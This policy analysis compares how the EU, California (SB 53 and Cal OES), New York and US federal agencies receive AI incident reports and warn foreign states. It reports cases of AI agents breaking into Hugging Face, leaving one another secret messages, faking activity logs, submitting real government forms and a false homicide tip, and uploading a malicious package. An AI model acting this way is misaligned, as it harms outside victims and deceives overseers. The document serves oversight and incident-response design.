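The main argument for having national governments send the notifications is that the EU treaties leave national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. The AI Act does not affect member states' powers in this area and excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. If a member state's armed forces built a dangerous model, the Office would probably never receive a report on it. National governments also hold most of the intelligence about attackers, and their agencies already have secure lines to allies.

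A warning about a cyber-capable model can easily touch on national security. It might reveal a software flaw that a national spy agency was using, or suggest which government was behind an attack. But if every such warning needed approval from all 27 member states, few would arrive in time. Clearance within a single government already delays some IHR notifications.

The nuclear pattern fits company reports better. When a report reaches the AI Office, the Commission should send the same notification to countries outside the EU and to the member states at the same time. Member states should keep the right to send their own warnings and should handle notifications about military models. Blaming a foreign government for an attack is a matter of foreign policy, so any such statement should come from the member states or the EU's foreign-policy chief.

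A member state might still need to stop the Commission from revealing a secret. The Council, where national governments meet, could agree in advance on a narrow exception that gives a government a few hours to ask for a particular detail to be removed, giving written reasons. If the government did not reply in time, the warning would go out.

Some governments may accept this. Hungary's technology minister said on 1 December that the EU should speak with one voice and start work on an international agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. But he was talking about negotiations, and governments that want a common position in a treaty may still object to Brussels sending urgent security messages.

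The Commission could use its Emergency Response Coordination Centre as the contact point. The centre organises help after disasters such as floods and earthquakes, and already works around the clock. Its duty officers could send and receive messages while the AI Office answered technical questions, much as Ireland's police and Environmental Protection Agency divide the work after a nuclear accident abroad.

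## California's emergency services office as recipient and judge

Under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, companies send reports to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in the state, so the office may receive reports about models used worldwide. Cal OES must review incident reports, but unlike the EU's AI Office, it has no right to test a model or demand a company's documents.

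### What companies must report

SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. The table follows the archive copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Developer report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Cal OES |
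| Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | An "appropriate" authority, such as the police |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models (large developers only) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Cal OES |
| Transparency report on a new model, with a summary of risk assessments from large developers | By release | The public, on the company's website |

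The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

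- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

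Under SB 53, a developer whose model weights are stolen does not have to tell Cal OES until somebody gets hurt, even if the model can break into common operating systems. The EU's five-day limit is slow, but it starts with the theft. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), late amendments narrowed the bill by limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm and dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030.

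An incident report must give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. It doesn't have to name the model. The company may file an amended report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to. An official drafting a warning to another government would need to ask the company for almost all the information in it.

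The 24-hour rule could help people abroad, because the developer must tell an authority "with jurisdiction" and the wording does not limit this to American authorities. If a model endangered patients in a German hospital, the company could reasonably call the German police. But Cal OES might not hear about it for two weeks, or at all, because the law leaves unclear whether the company must also file the ordinary report.

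The quarterly summary is the closest thing in SB 53 to a capability report that reaches the government before a model's release. Suppose a company sends its summaries at the end of each quarter and discovers in early July that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks. Cal OES might first read about this at the end of September. The law provides for written updates "as appropriate", but the company decides when that is. The summary also covers only risks from the company's own use of the model, so it may leave out what criminals could do with the model after release.

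### An attack below the threshold

Jonathan Snow, who heads Cal OES's homeland security division, told a state hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Nobody had been injured and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined its conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The agents had arguably deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions and using stolen answers, though they might just have used every means available. The attack took place during a test, but the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition, a materially greater catastrophic risk, was the hardest to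 meet.

METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate, published findings later in August showing that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make the deception much easier to establish, but a lawyer could still argue about catastrophic risk. Snow's reading was therefore defensible, and the fault lies mainly with the law. A company has to settle a difficult question about deception and future catastrophes before it knows whether it must send a short report. Arnold and Llerena point out that governments need incident reports to get the information that would answer such questions.

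Another case matters more for warning foreign governments because the victim was in another country. Mission Local also mentions a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, which the company had not previously disclosed. SB 53 didn't cover that incident either, and the company had no duty to tell anyone in California who might have passed the news on.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen it. The company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would help with cases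 like Hugging Face. But a company could still discover a dangerous capability without any agent misbehaving, and California would need to require companies to report that separately.

### Where Cal OES may send a report

Cal OES and the state's attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". The list includes no foreign government or international body, so Cal OES has no clear authority to send a confidential report abroad. It also cannot speak for the United States. Before passing on a report, it must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

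The law permits Cal OES to inform the federal government but does not require it to, and sets no deadline. Cal OES could receive a report on day 15 and hold it for another month without breaking the law.

The quarterly summaries are harder to share, because the list covers only incident reports and reports from company employees who raise concerns. SB 53 requires Cal OES to limit access to the summaries to "personnel with a specific need to know". A lawyer might argue that this includes a federal official, but it more naturally means the office's own staff. Arnold and Llerena call restrictions like this confusing, because assessments of unreleased models are among the most likely sources of information about national security. Under current law, Cal OES may send incident reports to the federal government but probably not the summaries, which could help prevent a disaster. California should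 at least let the office give the summaries to a federal assessor.

SB 53 protects secrets better because it exempts incident reports, summaries and employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist or competitor cannot obtain them by asking. The exemption does not bind the federal government, which has its own records law and exceptions, so Cal OES and the receiving agency should agree in advance on how to mark and store these documents.

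Companies may eventually be able to meet California's incident-reporting duty without reporting to Cal OES. The office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. The federal rule doesn't have to require any report to California. A company that declares it will follow the designated rule meets the state duty by following it, and breaks California law if it doesn't.

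This provision may be the most useful one in the statute for warning other countries. Reports would go directly to the federal government, which can notify foreign states. California could even make voluntary federal guidance enforceable against companies that chose this option. But Cal OES might then receive no reports, so it should insist on copies if it still wants to protect the state's hospitals and power companies.

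### Two positions and a web portal

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a secure web portal where companies and members of the public submit reports. The portal belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a part of Cal OES that coordinates the state government's cybersecurity work and shares information with other bodies, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The center is a sensible recipient for reports of cyberattacks, but not for reports about biological weapons.

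Earlier versions of SB 53 would have sent incident reports to the attorney general. The state's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight people (attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries) for its work under the bill, which included reviewing those reports. Amendments in September 2025 moved the reports to Cal OES, too late for the estimates to include that office's costs.

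Responsibility for receiving the reports moved to Cal OES, but the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) shows that the governor's budget still proposed eight positions for the Department of Justice. It proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to set up the channels for incident reports and summaries. That is less than the three positions and $668,000 a year that the same budget proposed for Cal OES to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations.

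Two people who each work about 40 hours a week cannot staff a desk for all 168 hours of the week. They also could not test a frontier model. The funding proposed for Cal OES is less than 1% of the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.

Cal OES has at least begun to recruit people who know the subject. Michael Chen, a co-author of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, now works there. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and treats how to sort incident reports as a choice the state still has to make. One or two experts could ask a company good questions and recognise an alarming answer, but they could not check the answer without access to the model.

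From January 2027, Cal OES must also publish an annual report to the governor and legislature, with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. The report will be too late and too vague to warn anyone. But if it showed almost no incidents for a year in which AI agents broke into several organisations, legislators would have official evidence that the threshold is too high.

### Could outside auditors do the testing?

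Two laws California passed in 2026 might supply some of the missing expertise. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety and risk of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up work on both, according to his office's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

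A register would tell Cal OES whom to call, and standards of independence would make the auditors' findings more credible abroad. Neither guarantees that an auditor will have access to the relevant model when it is needed. In November 2026 Newsom's administration recommended that California require companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release, which suggests that the two new laws do not already require it.

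An audit also differs from an urgent assessment. An auditor might spend weeks checking whether a company followed its own safety procedures, while Cal OES would need someone to test within days whether a particular model can break into a power company's network.

Cal OES could solve much of this by signing contracts in advance with a few qualified auditors. The contracts should keep the auditors on call, let them report directly to the office, and exclude any firm the developer already pays. The legislature would still have to give the auditors access to unreleased models, and someone with access to intelligence would still have to judge the danger to other countries.

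The November recommendations would also widen incident reporting and let the state order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. If legislators adopt them, Cal OES or another agency will need a reliable assessor to inform those orders, because shutting down a model on bad evidence could do serious damage. The same assessor could help with warnings to foreign states.

### For and against an emergency office

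The best argument for Cal OES is that it already handles urgent messages. Its State Warning Center is staffed day and night, and the office regularly works with the Federal Emergency Management Agency when California needs federal help. States already pass disease reports to the federal government, so a state relay for AI reports would have a precedent. Cal OES can also get help to victims in California while federal officials consider which foreign states to warn.

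These strengths will help only if the state connects the AI portal to them. The officers on duty need an alert when a report arrives and the telephone number of a federal office that deals with AI. A good relationship with the disaster agency is of limited use if the report should go to an agency that tests models.

Experience with emergencies does not guarantee technical competence either. Cal OES is replacing California's emergency telephone system. It expected to finish by 2022 at a five-year cost of $132 million, but it has spent $456.6 million since 2019 and now aims for 2030. The Senate committee's staff noted that the office's previous updates had left out or understated serious problems. Replacing a telephone network is a much bigger job than reading AI reports, but those updates matter here because the office would have to pass on bad news frankly.

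Arnold and Llerena argue that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national-security matters. Legitimacy is clearly a problem in California. When Newsom announced the November recommendations, he accused President Trump of leaving AI companies to regulate themselves, "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". Federal officials might therefore suspect that a warning from an office under the governor was politically motivated.

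Cal OES should therefore receive and relay reports, and leave the judgement to a body that can test models. Developers should send each report to both at the same time. Until the law requires this, Cal OES could adopt its own rule of forwarding every incident report within 24 hours unless a named official records a reason not to.

### New York and Illinois

Other states are also choosing agencies to receive developers' reports. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, as Kodama and Chen explain. The state has assigned oversight of the law to an office within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Bank supervisors are used to demanding documents from powerful companies, but they have no more experience testing AI models than California's emergency planners. Illinois's SB 315 also leaves the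 information with a state agency.

Arnold and Llerena found that the California, New York and Illinois laws define a critical safety incident identically, so the gaps in California's definition exist in the other two as well. Because New York's deadline is shorter, it could receive a report up to 12 days before California does. If all three states forwarded their own versions to Washington, federal officials might mistake one incident for three. Companies should give each incident a single reference number and use it in all their reports.

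## Washington's reporting process and technical centre

California can pass incident reports to the federal government, but no federal law specifically requires AI companies to send it reports directly. Two bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, had stalled in Congress when Lee and Hedlin wrote in October 2026. The government has mostly learned about dangerous models because companies chose to tell it, as Anthropic did with Mythos and OpenAI with Astra.

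AI companies must follow general rules on reporting cyber incidents, but these normally apply to the organisation that was attacked. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could describe the damage, but only OpenAI could explain which models had done it and whether others like them were still running.

Some of the federal bodies involved have new names. On 29 September President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

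### Two weeks in October

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) to coordinate federal AI policy and recommend how the government should oversee AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. They report directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI*.

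Five days later Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its models. Hoefer recounts one case in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed one visa application in May and 19 in August. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

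The SI Force responded that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was a national-security duty, not a voluntary step. The announcement specified no way to check compliance and no penalty, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. A task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one. Lee and Hedlin point out that the SI Force is not a regulator, and that somebody would have to turn its recommendations into enforceable measures. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September also doesn't require them to notify regulators, and it sets no deadlines.

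Companies still have good reasons to comply. The government had already cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, so few developers will want to risk the SI Force's response to a late report. But this pressure depends on which officials are in office and how they regard a particular company, so foreign governments can't base their plans on it.

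The SI Force adopted its charter on 15 October and put Michael in charge of building the reporting system. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. Two days later, Clayton said in a television interview that the force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk.

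The force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due on 1 February 2027 if the period runs from its creation, or on 12 February if it runs from the charter, as Stan counts it. As of early December, the force does not appear to have published a design for the reporting system.

The federal guidance came out faster. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is part, published ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Most of the document concerns how companies should restrict, monitor and shut down agents during training and testing. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

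The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises the part of the practices that covers government. Companies should meet any legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA. They should also voluntarily share information about control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center.

Washington's definitions are better for early warning than those in the statutes, because a control incident counts even if it happens during testing and harms nobody outside the company. The EU's AI Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on sale, and California's law mostly applies only after injury or great damage. However, Washington has attached no obligation to its definitions.

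The guidance also calls for companies to set criteria for how severe an incident is, but leaves a common severity score for future work. One company could therefore rate an event as minor while another rates the same event as serious. Until the agencies agree on a scale, an official deciding whether to warn another country should ignore the company's label and judge severity from the reported facts.

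### Eighty-one days in Philadelphia

Another case in Anthropic's report shows what takes up the time between an incident and a warning. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in a form, suggesting it might have information about a killing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

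The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. The delay has up to three parts, each of which needs a different remedy.

| Delay | In Philadelphia | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| From the event to its detection | 72 days | Monitoring agents and reviewing logs |
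| From detection to the company's report | 9 days | A reporting deadline |
| From the report to the affected party | None, because Anthropic contacted the police itself | A duty on the receiving body to pass reports on |

If a law had required Anthropic to report within 24 hours of discovery, the police would have learned of the tip only eight days sooner, after 73 days instead of 81. Better monitoring could have saved more than two months. The October guidance recommends sending agents' internet traffic through a monitored gateway and planting "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent goes outside its permitted limits.

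A reporting deadline would matter much more for capability reports. Testers usually know what a model has done soon after the test ends, so most of the delay comes from the company deciding what the result means and whether to tell anyone.

The third delay matters when the affected party is abroad. A test on randomly selected pages could just as easily have sent a false tip to the police in Lyon. Anthropic briefed the White House about cases involving American federal, state and local agencies and notified each agency. The French police would have depended on Anthropic, or an interested federal official, to notify them.

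Companies sometimes notify foreign victims directly, but slowly. OpenAI did so in Australia 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The article, by an executive at a security company, criticises NIST's guidance for being written only for organisations that train, test or deploy agents, not for those that agents break into. This is partly unfair, since under the guidance developers should coordinate with affected parties and set up channels for outsiders to report incidents to them. But a hospital or a foreign ministry would not learn from it whom to call in Washington.

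### A small testing centre

CAISSI is the federal body best suited to assessing these reports. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that CAISSI has run secure tests of advanced models and their safeguards, and that this experience informed the October guidance. In July, NIST launched a programme that tests models on hidden data. Developers can't train a model on answers they have never seen, so these tests could help an assessor tell whether a capability is real and new.

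The centre's budget is $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AISI. If each evaluator cost $300,000 a year (an invented figure) in pay, equipment and office space, the whole budget would pay for 50 people, less than half the size of AISI's technical staff, and leave nothing for computing.

Lee and Hedlin add that American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because AISI spends much of its time on American models. But CAISI is poorly funded for a country with so many leading developers.

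The workload could also be heavy. The TechRadar article reports roughly 30 disclosures of unauthorised actions by agents at four companies between July and October, and its author's tally is over 80. At that pace, CAISSI would receive 90 to 240 incident reports a year, or up to five a week. Some of the disclosures came from reviews of old records, so the true rate may be lower, but companies required to report may look harder for incidents.

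CAISSI's access to models depends largely on the companies and the White House. Lee and Hedlin want the White House to publish its current framework for testing advanced models and make it binding, either on its own authority or through a law such as the FRONTIER Act. They also doubt that any federal body has enough computing power to run its own tests. In August, NIST signed an agreement with the Energy Department's Office of Science, whose national laboratories run some very large computers. The agreement supports the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research, so CAISSI might not be able to use those machines at short notice.

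In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials test new models before AISI does, which makes this shortage worse for everyone else. If CAISI does that testing, AISI, the stronger assessor, will have to wait for an agency with a sixth of its funding. American officials may have sound security reasons for wanting to test first, but they could still let AISI start after a fixed number of days. That would also give them a second opinion before they warned anyone.

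### Who knows the attackers

CAISSI can find out what a model does, but the intelligence agencies know more about who might use it and against whom. The NSA collects foreign signals intelligence. It set up its AI Security Center in 2023, and this is apparently the body that has since taken the "super intelligence" name. The center brings together experts in cybersecurity, mathematics and AI, and works with companies and allies (NSA, 2025). Its main purpose is to protect AI in national-security systems and the defence industry, so it may know little about the software in Portuguese hospitals, for example.

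Clayton, as director of national intelligence, can ask all the intelligence agencies what they know. CISA knows a good deal about which American power companies and banks run a vulnerable product. The knowledge needed to judge a serious report is therefore spread across at least three agencies and the reporting company.

Sending voluntary reports to both CAISSI and the NSA's centre is a sensible start and resembles how AISI and the NCSC divided the work on Zero Energy. The two American centres would need a common deadline and one named official to combine their findings. Otherwise, each could wait for the other. Some of CAISSI's evaluators would also need security clearances to work with the NSA.

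The NSA is less suitable as the only judge because it may want to keep using a software flaw for espionage when a warning would lead other countries to fix it. Trump gave the SI Force the task of keeping America the world leader in the technology, so it may not welcome a finding that an American model endangers other countries. However, its members can get a quick decision from the president, which is valuable in an emergency. CAISSI should write down its technical conclusion before the NSA or the SI Force comments on it, so that any later change is visible.

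### Reporting to a government that prosecutes

Companies will also want to know what else the government might do with their reports. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which organises criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main point of contact with the SI Force. The task force will write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct and on judging companies' compliance measures, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

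The department describes its targets as foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. It may never take an interest in an honest developer, but a company lawyer who reads that the two task forces are in regular contact could reasonably advise engineers to write less. Ferguson's position at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, is another reason for caution.

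Prosecutors and regulators could agree not to use a prompt, accurate report as evidence against the company that sent it, while remaining free to investigate the event by other means and to punish concealment. That rule would be enough. Full immunity would go too far because it would protect a company that had ignored repeated warnings. The SI Force has not publicly offered the narrower rule, and it should settle the question before it makes reporting compulsory.

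### Would a capability report get through?

Michael's system and the October guidance overlap, but neither clearly covers a dangerous ability that testers discover when nothing has gone wrong. The table applies the published descriptions of both to five examples. The answers in the last column are provisional because Michael has not finished the design.

| Event | Control incident under the guidance? | Covered by Michael's system? |
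|---|---|---|
| An agent submits real visa applications during a test | Yes, if the action is "significant" | Yes |
| A monitor stops an agent just before it leaves its test environment | No, but it counts as a near-miss | Probably |
| A criminal jailbreaks a public model and uses it to attack a bank | No, because an adversary gave the instruction | Yes |
| Thieves copy a model's weights | No, because people did it | Yes |
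| A model takes over a simulated network, as its testers asked | No | Only if "other issues" includes capabilities |

The last example is what happened when AISI tested the Astra models on Zero Energy. The result was one of the year's most important findings for network defenders, but under the October guidance an American company that got the same result would not have to report it. OpenAI's first notice about Astra would not qualify either, because it described what the model might be able to do.

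Incident reports sometimes reveal capabilities anyway. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations. In a later assessment, Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5, which had gone to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Programmers in any country could have installed it. A federal assessor could have learned from that report that the controls had failed and that the model could attack a widely used source of software. But the package was public by then, and a report on the capability alone could have come earlier.

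NIST's longer-term plans also focus on incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST intends to revise its main incident-response manual, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. It will also examine what information companies and agencies need to share. This work could improve the evidence in developers' reports, but it is not designed to make companies report dangerous test results.

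Some proposals from outside government go further. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. This would cover one important capability, speeding up AI research itself. Fist, Khan and colleagues oppose creating a regulatory apparatus that officials could easily misuse, but in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* they also want the government to have a better view of automated AI research.

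Michael could add capabilities without inventing a new scientific standard, because most leading developers already set thresholds for dangerous abilities in their own safety policies. The system could call for a report within, say, three days after a test shows that a model has crossed the company's highest threshold, or after the company concludes that it cannot rule this out. The report would name the exact version, the tests, the state of the safeguards and the planned release date.

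Companies' thresholds differ, and a company could raise its own to avoid reporting. CAISSI should therefore also publish a few minimum triggers, such as a model breaking into a well-defended test network without help. The "cannot rule out" trigger would have applied to Astra from OpenAI's first notice, when the company was still unsure.

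## Choosing the agency that notifies foreign states

Suppose Michael's system gives the US government a prompt report about a dangerous American model, and CAISI judges it correctly. Someone still has to notify Germany, Japan and China. This could be the agency that received the report or tested the model, or one that knows little about AI but talks to foreign governments every day.

### Six candidates

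The table rates six kinds of agency on the five tests for a route. The ratings are rough judgements about a typical agency of each kind. A joint centre is an office that two or more agencies staff together, for example with a diplomat in charge and a model tester as deputy.

| Candidate | Speed | Authority to speak for the state | Technical judgement | Protection of secrets | Resistance to pressure |
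|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Medium: gets the report first, but keeps office hours | Weak without a special mandate | Medium: can demand evidence, but may lack testers | Medium: used to trade secrets, less so to intelligence | Medium: has legal powers, but also its own record to defend |
| Technical institute | Medium: knows its foreign counterparts, but has no night desk | Weak | Strong | Medium | Medium: may depend on companies for access |
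| Foreign ministry | Medium: reachable at night, but needs expert advice | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak: has relations to protect |
| Emergency centre | Strong | Medium: already exchanges disaster messages abroad | Weak | Medium | Medium: no stake in the model, but little standing |
| Defence or intelligence body | Strong | Medium: allies accept its messages, others may not | Medium: knows attackers better than models | Strong | Weak: may want to keep a capability secret |
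| Joint centre | Strong, if it has a night desk | Strong, if a diplomat heads it | Strong, if testers belong to it | Medium: more people see the report | Medium: several agencies see the same finding |

With two points for each "strong" rating and one for each "medium", the joint centre would score highest with eight, followed by the defence or intelligence body with six. But the joint centre's score rests partly on the table's assumption that it combines its members' strengths. Adding up points also hides failures that other strengths can't make up for. For example, an intelligence agency's speed and secrecy don't help foreign hospitals if it decides not to tell them about a software flaw.

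The nuclear regulators of Bulgaria and Lithuania notify foreign governments themselves, so a regulator can do this if its state authorizes it. But an AI regulator would have a conflict of interest, because a warning about a model it was supposed to supervise might expose its own mistakes. The developer's lawyers would also probably treat any warning as the start of a case against their client.

Evaluators at a technical institute such as AISI can explain a test result to a foreign colleague in minutes. But AISI relies on companies for early access to their models, and a company might be slower to send its next model if AISI also notified foreign governments of the dangers. Having another office send the notifications would protect that relationship.

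A foreign ministry has embassies, secure lines and staff who know which official in another capital can act. It also has reasons to delay a warning. Trump and Xi Jinping were preparing in early December for their fourth meeting of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Their second and third were in September and November. A diplomat who had to send Beijing an embarrassing warning that autumn would nearly always have risked spoiling an upcoming summit.

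An emergency centre can send a notification at any hour, and it has no stake in a company's reputation or an upcoming summit. But its duty officer cannot answer the recipient's questions about the AI model.

Defence and intelligence agencies can exchange secret details safely with their allies. The cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, some of which belong to intelligence services, regularly publish joint warnings about attackers. But other governments may distrust a message from a defence or intelligence agency. An Indonesian official, for example, might reasonably hesitate to open a file from the NSA with instructions for repairing a government network.

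None of the first five candidates is strong on both authority and technical judgement, so a government has to combine at least two agencies, as has been tried in other fields.

### Pairing diplomats with technicians

The United Nations has run a directory of contact points for cyber incidents since May 2024, and more than 100 countries have joined it. Each country can name a diplomatic contact, usually in its foreign ministry, and a technical contact, usually in the national team that responds to cyberattacks. UN staff send test messages every six months to check that the contacts answer.

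Suppose hackers attack a Brazilian power company through rented servers in Poland. Brazil's technical contact can ask the Polish one to preserve the servers' records and cut off the attackers. Diplomats can make clear that Brazil is asking for help and isn't accusing Poland of the attack. The two conversations require different people and can take place at the same time.

The directory is voluntary, nobody has to answer a request, and the recipient can't use it to judge whether a claim is true. But it would be the easiest starting point for AI, because a government could add its model testers to its entry without negotiating a treaty. That would help with reports about models that can break into networks, but a report about biological weapons would need to go to other contacts.

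The United States and Russia went further in June 2013, when they agreed on three links for cyber incidents.

| Link | Who used it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The two countries' computer emergency response teams | Exchanging information about malicious software |
| Formal | The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow | Asking about cyber incidents of national concern |
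| Political | A White House cyber official and a senior official of Russia's Security Council | Managing a crisis by telephone |

Under this arrangement, a technician could send details of a virus without involving the White House, and a president's adviser didn't have to explain the virus. The regular cyber talks lapsed after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The link between the nuclear centres survived, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. There is little sign that the warning changed Russia's behaviour, but it arrived through a channel both governments recognised as official.

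The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened in 1988 to exchange notices about missiles and other weapons. Staff in Washington work around the clock and send most messages in standard formats, so they don't have to draft sensitive letters overnight. Under the New START treaty alone, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023, nearly six a day. When Russia suspended its part in the treaty in February 2023, it stopped sending those notices but said that it would keep announcing missile launches under a narrower agreement from 1988, which both sides found useful.

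The State Department runs the American centre. Karson and Koh explain in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the centre's director is a State Department official and its deputy is a senior military officer, traditionally from the Air Force. The diplomat gives the centre authority to speak for the government, and the officer understands the weapons. The Russian centre belongs to the defence ministry, so the two countries on a channel do not need to run it from the same kind of agency.

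A government that announces a missile launch planned the launch itself, so it doesn't need an assessor. But governments learn about dangerous AI models from companies, whose reports may be wrong or late. An AI version of the centre would therefore need more technical staff than the nuclear one, and a direct line to the developers.

### A proposal for Washington and Beijing

Karson and Koh work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They published provisional recommendations for an AI incident channel between the United States and China after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 but before the two governments agreed to create one.

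In the United States, the State Department would lead, with support from CAISSI (then called CAISI). State has the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center and a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which should deal with threats from cyber-capable models. CAISSI has testing agreements with the major American developers and is the government's main contact with them. Karson and Koh suggest an "AI Risk Reduction Center" modelled on the nuclear centre, with a director from State and a deputy from CAISSI.

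China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator. The ministry is State's natural counterpart but lacks technical expertise. Sun Xiaobo, who heads its arms-control department, is also its coordinator for AI affairs and co-chaired China's AI dialogue with Britain. The CAC oversees the security assessments that AI models must pass before release, and it is close to the senior leadership.

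The CAC could also lead, which would put American officials in direct contact with technical staff. But it is both a state agency and an organ of the Communist Party, and Karson and Koh say it should probably take part in its state role. The choice between the CAC and the foreign ministry is fairly even, because the ministry would be easier to recognise as speaking for the government but having the CAC lead would remove a handover.

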